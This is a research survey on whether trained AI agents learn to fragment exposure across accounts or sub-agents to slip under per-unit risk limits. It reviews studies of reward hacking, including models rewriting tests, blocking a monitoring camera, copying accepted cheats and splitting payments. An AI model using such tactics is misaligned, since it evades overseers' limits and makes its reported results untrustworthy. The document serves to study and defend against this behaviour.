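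The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to exploit the checkers, but Qwen tried less often. EleutherAI suspects this is why its Qwen models learned so slowly, though it had not yet trained GPT-OSS by reinforcement learning for comparison.

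### Estimating a very small probability

If developers knew in advance how often a model would split an exposure, they could compare that rate with the number of rollouts they planned. But measuring a rate of one in a billion directly takes billions of attempts. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI tried a shortcut called importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let the model continue, and then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

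$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the opening used in attempt *i*, and *E*ᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model would write the opening with probability *p*, and the source of the openings writes it with probability *q*. Suppose the model would write a certain opening once in a million attempts, and exploits the checker in half of the attempts that begin with it. Exploits that begin this way would then occur, on average, once per two million of the model's own attempts.

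The openings came from a copy of GPT-OSS 20B that EleutherAI had fine-tuned to produce exploits. EleutherAI applied the method to several checkpoints of another copy that gradually learned to exploit during fine-tuning, and compared the estimates with rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
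| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |

The early estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. At the measured rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts would be expected to produce about 22 exploits, whereas the first estimate implied almost no chance of even one. The measured rate is uncertain because direct sampling had found only a couple of exploits in around 10,000 attempts at that point.

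The method missed the most common route to an exploit. Its openings all pointed towards deliberate cheating, but 35 of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model had written code that happened to fool the checker. By checkpoint 44, only a sixth of the exploits arose this way. An agent might likewise open its first extra account without considering the threshold, so a search for suspicious reasoning could miss the start of fragmentation.

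The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it separated all six cases in which the exploit rate would later exceed 10% from all ten in which it would not. However, eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. EleutherAI also used fine-tuning on examples throughout, so it is unknown whether the trend would predict exploits as well in reinforcement learning, where a model has to find the exploit itself.

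## Must reward from one unit influence decisions made in another?

Reward from one unit has to influence decisions in another only if the immediate reward from opening a new unit doesn't justify opening it. If each account earns its own interest at once, an agent trained only on immediate reward will open all five. If the reward comes later, training has to credit it to the earlier decisions, or training will discourage the split.

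### Five accounts, one after another

Suppose the agent opens one account per step, and each account after the first costs $50. If every full account pays $200 in the same step, each extra account immediately gains the agent $150. The discount factor then makes no difference, and the agent learns to open five accounts whether it is 0 or 0.99.

Now take the bank that pays $1,000 only to customers with $50,000 on deposit. The second, third and fourth accounts each lose $50, and the fifth gains $950. This is what each decision is worth to an agent that goes on to fill all five:

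| Account the agent opens | Discount factor of 0 | Discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $766 |
| Second | −$50 | $773 |
| Third | −$50 | $832 |
| Fourth | −$50 | $891 |
| Fifth | $950 | $950 |

At a discount factor of 0, training teaches the agent not to open a second account, so it never reaches the point where opening a fifth would pay. At 0.99, the second account is worth $773, but the agent can learn this only after it happens to try the full sequence. Any discount factor above about 0.44 makes the second account worth opening.

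By contrast, an agent with a fixed horizon of three steps counts the rewards of the current step and the next two in full and ignores later ones. It therefore considers three losses of $50 and stops at one account.

All this assumes the five steps belong to one episode. If the agent opens each account in a separate episode and the accounts stay open between episodes, the return for the second account ends at −$50, whatever the discount factor.

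### One score for the whole attempt

Most training of language-model agents credits the attempt as a whole. GRPO, the group comparison described earlier, gives the same credit to every token the model writes in a rollout, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose four rollouts earn $0, $0, −$50 and $800, and the last one filled all five accounts and paid for four of them. The average is $187.50, so every decision in the last rollout gets $612.50 of credit, including the three that lost money on their own. Accounts or sub-agents that the model creates within one rollout therefore meet the credit condition automatically.

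The credit is imprecise, though. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails, a bad tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good ones after it. Similarly, the few tokens that open a second account share their credit with everything else the agent did, so training may need many successful rollouts to distinguish them from the rest.

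Better credit assignment would help an agent discover splitting sooner. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* selects a segment of a rollout, runs continuations from its start and end, and compares how often each set succeeds. If the segment improved the odds, its tokens get extra credit. Developers want this because it helps agents learn long tasks, but it would also give extra credit to the decision to split if splitting made the task succeed.

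### Training each step separately

A developer can also cut the connection on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose training each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) The policy picks

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\big],$$

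where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the overseer's approval. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, with any foresight coming from the overseer.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired plan that includes two or more steps "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. Earning $1,000 from five accounts arguably fits this definition under either bank, because it takes all five deposits. But short-sighted training removes the incentive only under the second bank. Under the first, each deposit earns a reward by itself, so only the overseer's disapproval could stop the agent.

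Their main theorem is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has such an incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a causal diagram in which an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward. In ordinary training all those rewards belong to the objective, so there is a path from the action to each of them. MONA leaves the later rewards out, so no path through a later state reaches the objective. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

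### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not coverage. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both kinds of training, but ordinary training also credited the program's score to the test-writing step.

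After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on independent tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, so lack of exploration doesn't explain why the MONA agent didn't adopt it.

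The second experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, so the agent could score more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole and then pushing in the first. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for different horizons. With a horizon of one step the agent never blocked the camera, but with longer horizons it increasingly did. When they changed the game so that blocking took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. This matches the example of the five accounts, where opening the second is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon reaches the fifth.

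They also trained neural networks on this game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the ordinary agent ended up blocking the camera in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary one. In another test, agents that started out always blocking the camera unlearned this behavior under MONA. This test is better evidence about incentives than the main comparison because its agents had already learned to block the camera.

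These are small, purpose-built tasks, and neither has a risk threshold. The overseer's forecasts in the grid game also came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath used a learned overseer instead and again saw no blocking, but the best agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so those agents may not have been competent enough to cheat.

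### What the overseer has to get right

MONA agents will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary agents, and they won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time. They advise against using MONA on current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

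The protection also disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each step on what happened when a frozen model finished the task from there. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent learned to create situations that the frozen model would exploit. An overseer who approved the second account after seeing that such plans end with $1,000 would make the same mistake.

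Even approval based only on a forecast can lead the agent to split its exposure again. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. With the all-or-nothing bank, that policy is to open five accounts. So the overseer has to forecast something other than the reward, such as whether the owner would want the plan to go ahead. An overseer who checks each new account against the $10,000 limit would find nothing wrong with any of them.

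Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that the agent won't split, either. If accounts are free, filling the second, third and fourth brings no reward or penalty, so training doesn't discourage it. An agent that happened to fill four would then be rewarded for filling the fifth.

### Selection among trained models

Five years before MONA, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that short-sighted training can fail if a second training process runs on top of it. They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

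| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, much like paying for an account that brings a return only later. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and with ordinary REINFORCE training it did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% at regular intervals. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and an agent that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperators. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more likely. An outer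 loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over several steps had the same effect.

One short-sighted method, Q-learning, failed without any outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward for each action, and in 10 of 30 runs it ended up mostly cooperating. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, which makes cooperation look better than it is. This happened only from a particular starting point; otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

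Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through copies of the environment. If one agent pays for accounts two to four and another takes over before the fifth, the second agent collects the $1,000 and the first has no advantage. Swapping reduced cooperation to near its normal level in most tests. It didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had led to faster and larger changes in users' interests.

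How much this matters depends on the strength of the outer loop. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the span that designers call an episode from the span over which training rewards the model, and uses these results to show that the two can differ. But Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the training inside them in many cases. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the best also create an outer loop, which Carlsmith considers weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme.

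For the accounts, the outer loop could be a developer who trains 20 agents on separate episodes and deploys the one that earned the most in total. If one of them habitually opens an account in every episode, it wins by $800 under the all-or-nothing bank. The developer has then selected for splitting without rewarding it in training. But choosing among 20 agents can't produce a habit that none of them has, and training continues to penalize this habit by $50 per account.

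### Memory and rewards that span episodes

Some developers now reward agents across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on trials of up to three attempts at the same task. After each attempt the model wrote a reflection, which it could read in the next one along with the record of what it had done. The return for an action in attempt *n* was

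$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where *g* is the ordinary return within one attempt and γ_traj, set to 0.6 by default, discounts the later attempts. The training also rewarded each reflection by the result of the attempt after it. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, success rates rose by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

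*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar formula but scores each episode by its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the last episode's score, so earlier episodes matter only for how they affect the last one.

Both methods are meant to make agents explore early and use what they learn later. If each episode had its own risk limit, they would also let rewards in one unit reinforce decisions made in another. Suppose the agent opens one account per episode under the all-or-nothing bank, and the accounts stay open. At a factor of 0.6, the second account is worth about $107 in a trial of five episodes, so training would favour opening it. A trial of three episodes would end too early for training to favour it. The agents that Jiang and colleagues trained couldn't have built up an exposure this way, because every attempt restarted the task from the same position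 and only the memory carried over.

Memory alone lets an agent continue a split but gives it no incentive to do so. A note that three accounts are full helps the next session open the fourth, but if training scores that session separately, the fourth account still loses it $50. The agent regains the incentive when training rewards the note for what happens later, as it does when reflections are trained.

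A model could also aim for the total without any such reward. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained to collect gold coins within a ten-minute episode but learns to want as many as possible over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward in training, but the second would give the model a reason to collect fewer coins in one episode to collect more in another.

### One action that creates many units

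Short-sighted training doesn't discourage splitting if the agent can set up the whole split in one step. An agent that runs a script to open and fill all five accounts earns $1,000 and pays $200, for an immediate gain of $800, so splitting is profitable even at a discount factor of 0. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that training a chatbot with each response treated as a single action resembles short-sighted training. But a single response can contain a script that opens and fills all five accounts.

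Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In their programming task, for instance, the agent could have written a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. They advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own. Under a per-unit threshold, that means a step should not be able to create more units than the designer would accept at once. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can already start a group of sub-agents in one step.

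## How do prior knowledge and stronger optimisation change the odds?

A pretrained language model may already know how to split an exposure, so it doesn't have to discover the strategy by chance. Training can then make the model habitually use a plan that it first proposed only occasionally, and the more a developer optimises the score, the rarer the plan can be at the start and still become a habit. But prior knowledge can also end a search early, and some models don't use exploits that they understand.

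### Knowing, proposing and reinforcing

Unlike the agent in the earlier examples, which began with random choices, a language model starts with what it learned from its training text, which includes many descriptions of splitting. For example, auditors warn of contracts divided to stay below an approval limit. Money launderers have long used helpers to move a reportable sum in small transfers, and *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) cites research on this from as early as 1989.

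Models can also recognise the strategy. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) gave several automated judges a sentence in which an agent plans three payments to stay under a per-transaction limit. A language model gave it a suspicion score of 0.95 out of 1, while a standard scanner for manipulated prompts gave it zero.

Proposing a strategy is a further step. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked language models to devise ways of minimising US taxes, and one model found a strategy that was apparently new. In one scenario of *FinVault* (2026), a safety test for financial agents, an attacker tries to get the agent to divide a large remittance into smaller ones. In both cases, someone asks for the strategy. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) comes closer to unprompted behaviour, because the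 researchers built a loophole into each request but nobody asked the models to exploit it. When a user's request conflicted with a model's other instructions, models sometimes chose a convenient misreading, such as taking "some" to mean one.

Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so knowing the five-account plan doesn't help a model that never proposes it. A model that proposes it even rarely will succeed far more often than an agent that fills each account by chance. None of these studies measured how often a model proposes splitting when nobody has suggested it.

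### How a small seed grows

While a behaviour is rare, the average push that training gives to its log-odds is roughly proportional to its probability *p*, and that push raises *p* itself in proportion to *p*. Together, these give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx k\,p^2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad t_{\text{common}} \approx \frac{1}{k\,p_0},$$

where *t* counts training steps, *p*₀ is the starting probability and *k* depends on the reward and the step size. A behaviour that starts at 1% therefore becomes common about 100 times sooner than one that starts at 0.01%. Half of that time passes before the probability has doubled even once. This simple model leaves out luck and everything else that training changes.

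*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested what a small seed does in practice. Models had to combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that checked it. During reinforcement learning, a model earned the reward if the test passed. Khalifa and colleagues also checked every answer against the original problem but did not use the result in the reward. They counted an attempt as hacking if it passed the test without solving the original problem.

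The seed came from a common way of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. They fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then trained them with GRPO on new problems.

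Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct allows the cleanest comparison:

| Before reinforcement learning | Hacking after it |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on all 15,599 solutions | 96% |
| Fine-tuning with the cheats removed | near zero |

The model trained without the cheats also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than any other version. So the cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the hacking.

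A further control varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Three smaller models began hacking earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the speed, and all versions ended with a hacking rate near 80%. For the other two models, a share of 5% also led to a lower final rate.

With 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, a model that cheated as often as its examples would produce about three cheats per step. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on junk answers, in which nothing took hold when the model started with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded answers per step.

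But a seed wasn't always necessary or sufficient. Two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the cheats. The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B copied o4-mini and rewrote the test in almost every hack, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered hacking without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

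The main lesson for splitting comes from the filter Khalifa and colleagues used, which kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats. A developer who collects successful runs of a purchasing agent, and discards those in which a payment exceeded the limit, would similarly keep every run that split a payment. The analogy is limited because a cheat in Countdown-Code takes one edit in one answer, and Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether exploits that extend over many turns spread in the same way.

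During reinforcement learning, a penalty for each hack brought the hacking rate below 20% and let honest performance recover. A strict instruction not to touch the test also stopped most hacking, but honest solutions fell to zero. The penalty relied on a simple comparison of files before and after each attempt. An equivalent detector for splitting would have to add up exposure across units.

### Does reinforcement learning itself raise the odds?

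Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An honest solution always existed, but so did shortcuts, such as reading a leftover file with the answers or inventing an intermediate result. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Jobs solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
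|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and pretraining. Their developers then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero.

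However, besides receiving more reinforcement learning, R1-Zero also skipped the fine-tuning that V3 had, which may have taught V3 to avoid shortcuts. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models with a stronger focus on reasoning through reinforcement learning also had higher exploit rates, but those models differ in even more ways.

Thaman also reports that the gap between V3 and R1-Zero appeared in all four types of job, but that breakdown is hard to interpret. It gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8%, yet each type had only 60 separately scored steps and at most 35 chains of steps, so even one exploit would produce a rate above 1%. The overall gap doesn't depend on this breakdown.

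The harder versions required more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and all 13 models exploited the shortcuts more. A tight per-unit threshold might have a similar effect, since it makes a task harder to complete within one unit but makes it no harder to use a second.

Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grading code, with almost no loss in the share of jobs solved. So the exploit rate depends on the environment as well as the model's training.

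### From understanding an exploit to using it

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how an exploit develops during training, which comparing finished models doesn't reveal. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests, which a program could exploit in three ways, such as by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong solution might pass. Two other models graded the answers.

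| Approximate training step | What the model had begun to do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judge whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | Predict whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explain how a wrong solution could pass |
| 164 | Hack in at least a quarter of its attempts |

The model could explain the exploits about 60 steps before it used them regularly. When a checkpoint had a hack rate below 5% but answered all three questions well, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. A developer who only counts hacks could therefore miss an exploit that the model can already explain.

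Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it hacked in 40% of its attempts, and continued training the copies under different rewards. In each of three copies, they closed two of the three exploits. After 60 more steps, each copy had switched to the remaining exploit, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. An agent that can no longer open accounts might likewise turn to sub-agents, if those also have separate limits. But that would be a larger change than in the experiment, where all three exploits were ways to cheat the same tests.

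Another copy received the true reward, based on complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but it could explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed tests, and the hack rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 from the original starting point. Part of the difference may come from the extra training in programming. A model trained on the true reward from the start would have been a better comparison, because it would never have learned to hack. Still, the result suggests that an agent that has learned to split its exposure could quickly resume doing so if a limit on the total lapsed.

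### Larger models and early success

Researchers saw behaviour shift abruptly with capability before they trained language models as agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained conventional agents on nine flawed rewards, and for four of these, behaviour changed suddenly as the agent's network grew. In a traffic simulation, small networks let a car merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed of all the cars but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

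Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8% of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. They tested too few sizes to locate a threshold, but their results show why testing a small model may reveal little about a larger one.

More competence doesn't always lead to a better search. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid games for safety testing into text and trained Qwen2.5 models on four of them. In one, a boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth across a single arrow, earning about 22 points while making almost no progress around the track.

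Completing laps would have earned about 50 points under the same reward, so the models missed the better policy, much as the agent in the earlier grid experiment settled for the nearby pit. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could read the grid and found the nearest reward at once, so training reinforced that behaviour before they had tried a full lap. Assigning credit to individual steps didn't help, and neither did a longer history of past moves. In another game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

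A model's first attempts may therefore matter more than its capability. An agent that competently fills one account might keep doing that, even if using five accounts would pay more. If it starts by dividing the money, training could entrench that plan just as quickly.

The grid games had nothing resembling a risk threshold, and some failures came from misunderstanding, because the prompts didn't explain the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model that they hadn't trained on the game, and its score for actual progress rose from −9 to 22 when they told it to complete laps. In the trained models, however, the gap between reward and progress appeared only after reinforcement learning.

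### One discovery, many agents

When agents can read one another's work, only one of them has to discover a strategy. Suppose 256 agents share a record of their work, and each has a 0.1% chance of thinking of the five-account plan. The chance that at least one does is 23%, and the others can then copy the plan.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such copying, with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

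| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The record showed an agent a method that worked and suggested that the method was acceptable. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Under a per-unit threshold, each account in a split would pass its check, so a shared record would list the whole series as accepted.

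Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they gave warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid didn't assign all the cheating neighbours at random, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

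The habit didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%.

No agent's weights changed in these experiments, so the cheats spread only through what agents read. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered training data. The Countdown-Code results suggest that reinforcement learning could amplify the cheating, since a small share of such examples was enough there. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they show more about copying than about discovery.

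### Models that know an exploit but don't use it

Knowing about an exploit, or being capable enough to find one, doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most jobs and took no shortcuts on the standard versions. Model rankings may depend on the setting, though. Vaid cites another team that found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy hacks from a teammate's code.

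A model that shows no exploits in a test can also still produce them often enough for training to reinforce. Given the number of attempts in Thaman's benchmark, the true rate could be as high as 1.3% even when none are observed. At 256 rollouts per step, that rate would produce about three exploits per step of further training.

Training can leave a model with knowledge of an exploit that it doesn't always use. Among the models Beigi and colleagues compared, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at explaining exploits after training, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. It still hacked in 48% of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues told a model during training to use the loophole, and it did so in nearly every attempt. When they removed the instruction for the test, hacking almost disappeared.

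It is unclear whether such restraint would extend to splitting. Most of the exploits in these studies involve altering a test, faking a result or writing code for one known check, often against an explicit instruction. A model trained to avoid them may have learned to follow rules as written, which wouldn't stop it from opening a fifth account for $10,000. It might refuse if it learned to respect the purpose of a rule, or if it associates small payments with money laundering. No experiment with Countdown-Code, the Reward Hacking Benchmark, the grid games or shared records let an agent build up exposure across separately limited units, so we can't tell from them which of these possibilities holds.

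A group of agents can also exceed a limit on the total without a strategy. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which five service agents can each compensate the same customer within their own approval limits. Together, the payments can exceed the company's cap on compensation, although each one looks reasonable to the agent that makes it. Training each agent not to game its limit wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen without any agent trying to game its limit.

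## What have learning agents, people and firms been seen to do?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an agent against a per-unit risk threshold while letting it create units. The evidence comes from learning agents in similar situations and from people and firms that faced real thresholds.

The table ranks six cases by how many of the conditions for fragmentation they meet. It leaves out hidden correlation, which an agent doesn't need under a pure per-unit rule and which none of these cases tested.

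| Case | Rule checks each unit but not the total | Control over units | Exploration | Reward crosses units | Optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated taxpayers that move income between years | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, which created useless sub-agents | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trading agents that divide large orders | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
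| Tax schemes found by evolutionary search | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Craftax agents with an allowance per episode | yes | partly | yes | no | yes |
| Service agents that pay the same customer | yes | no | no | no | no |

A case with a high count is not necessarily a close match. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could create units but gained no extra room for exposure by doing so. The Craftax agents had a limit per unit but nothing to gain from starting new episodes. No trained agent in the six cases profited from creating units that each came with a fresh risk allowance.

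### Simulated taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a tax experiment in a small economy where four agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Each episode has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the end of each year, every agent pays tax on that year's income, and the four share the revenue equally. An agent's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with its coins and falls with the work it does.

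The agents learned under several tax schedules. One copied the US federal rates of 2018, which rise from 10% to 37% with income. Another came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and a third from an AI planner that learned to balance equality against productivity. Under the Saez and AI schedules, agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which lowered their total tax. A later version of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports that high-income agents alternated in this way, but that no agents did so under the US schedule.

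The difference comes from the shape of the schedule. Suppose an agent earns 400 coins over two years. The table compares the US rates with an invented schedule that takes 40% of the first 160 coins each year and 20% of the rest.

| Tax over two years | 200 coins in each year | 400 coins in one year, none in the other |
|---|---|---|
| US schedule, with rising rates | 90.6 | 115.2 |
| Invented schedule, with falling rates | 144 | 112 |

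With falling rates, the agent saves 32 coins by earning everything in one year, because it pays the high rate on its first 160 coins only once. It would have received a quarter of that tax back as its share of the revenue, so its net gain is 24 coins. With rising rates, the same move costs it 24.6 coins in extra tax. In general, if *T* is a fixed schedule whose rates never fall as income rises, then for incomes *z*₁ to *z*ₙ with average *z̄*,

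$$T(z_1) + \dots + T(z_n) \ge n\,T(\bar z),$$

so no pattern of income is taxed less than an even one.

The AI planner's schedule is only partly regressive. In the 2020 version, its top rate, on income above 510 coins, is higher than that of the other schedules, but it taxes income between 160 and 510 coins at a lower rate than the US schedule does. In the 2021 version, rates are highest between 39 and 160 coins and lower above that, so an agent that has passed 160 coins does better to keep earning in the same year than to start again at the high rate in the next.

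So these agents bunched their income, whereas fragmentation means dividing an exposure. The US schedule is the one that rewards dividing, since an even spread brings the lowest tax. However, the 2021 comparison couldn't have shown whether agents learned to divide, because Zheng and colleagues compared the tax that agents paid with the tax on the same average income in every year. By the inequality above, that comparison can never show a saving under the US schedule, whatever the agents have learned. One could instead compare how much incomes varied from year to year under the US schedule and with no tax.

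By the same inequality, if rates fall with income, any variation in an agent's income saves tax, even when the income varies for unrelated reasons. In a no-tax example from the 2020 version, one agent built several houses early on and then switched to selling materials. A similar change in income would look like tax avoidance under a falling schedule. The regular alternation in the published example is better evidence of a learned strategy than the tax saving, but that example follows a single agent through one episode.

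The agents had good conditions for learning. Their discount factor was 0.998 per step in the 2021 version, so a reward one tax year later still counted for about 82% of its value. They could see the tax rate on their next coin and how much of the year had passed. All agents shared one set of network weights, so a strategy one agent discovered became available to the others. They trained for a billion steps after taxes began.

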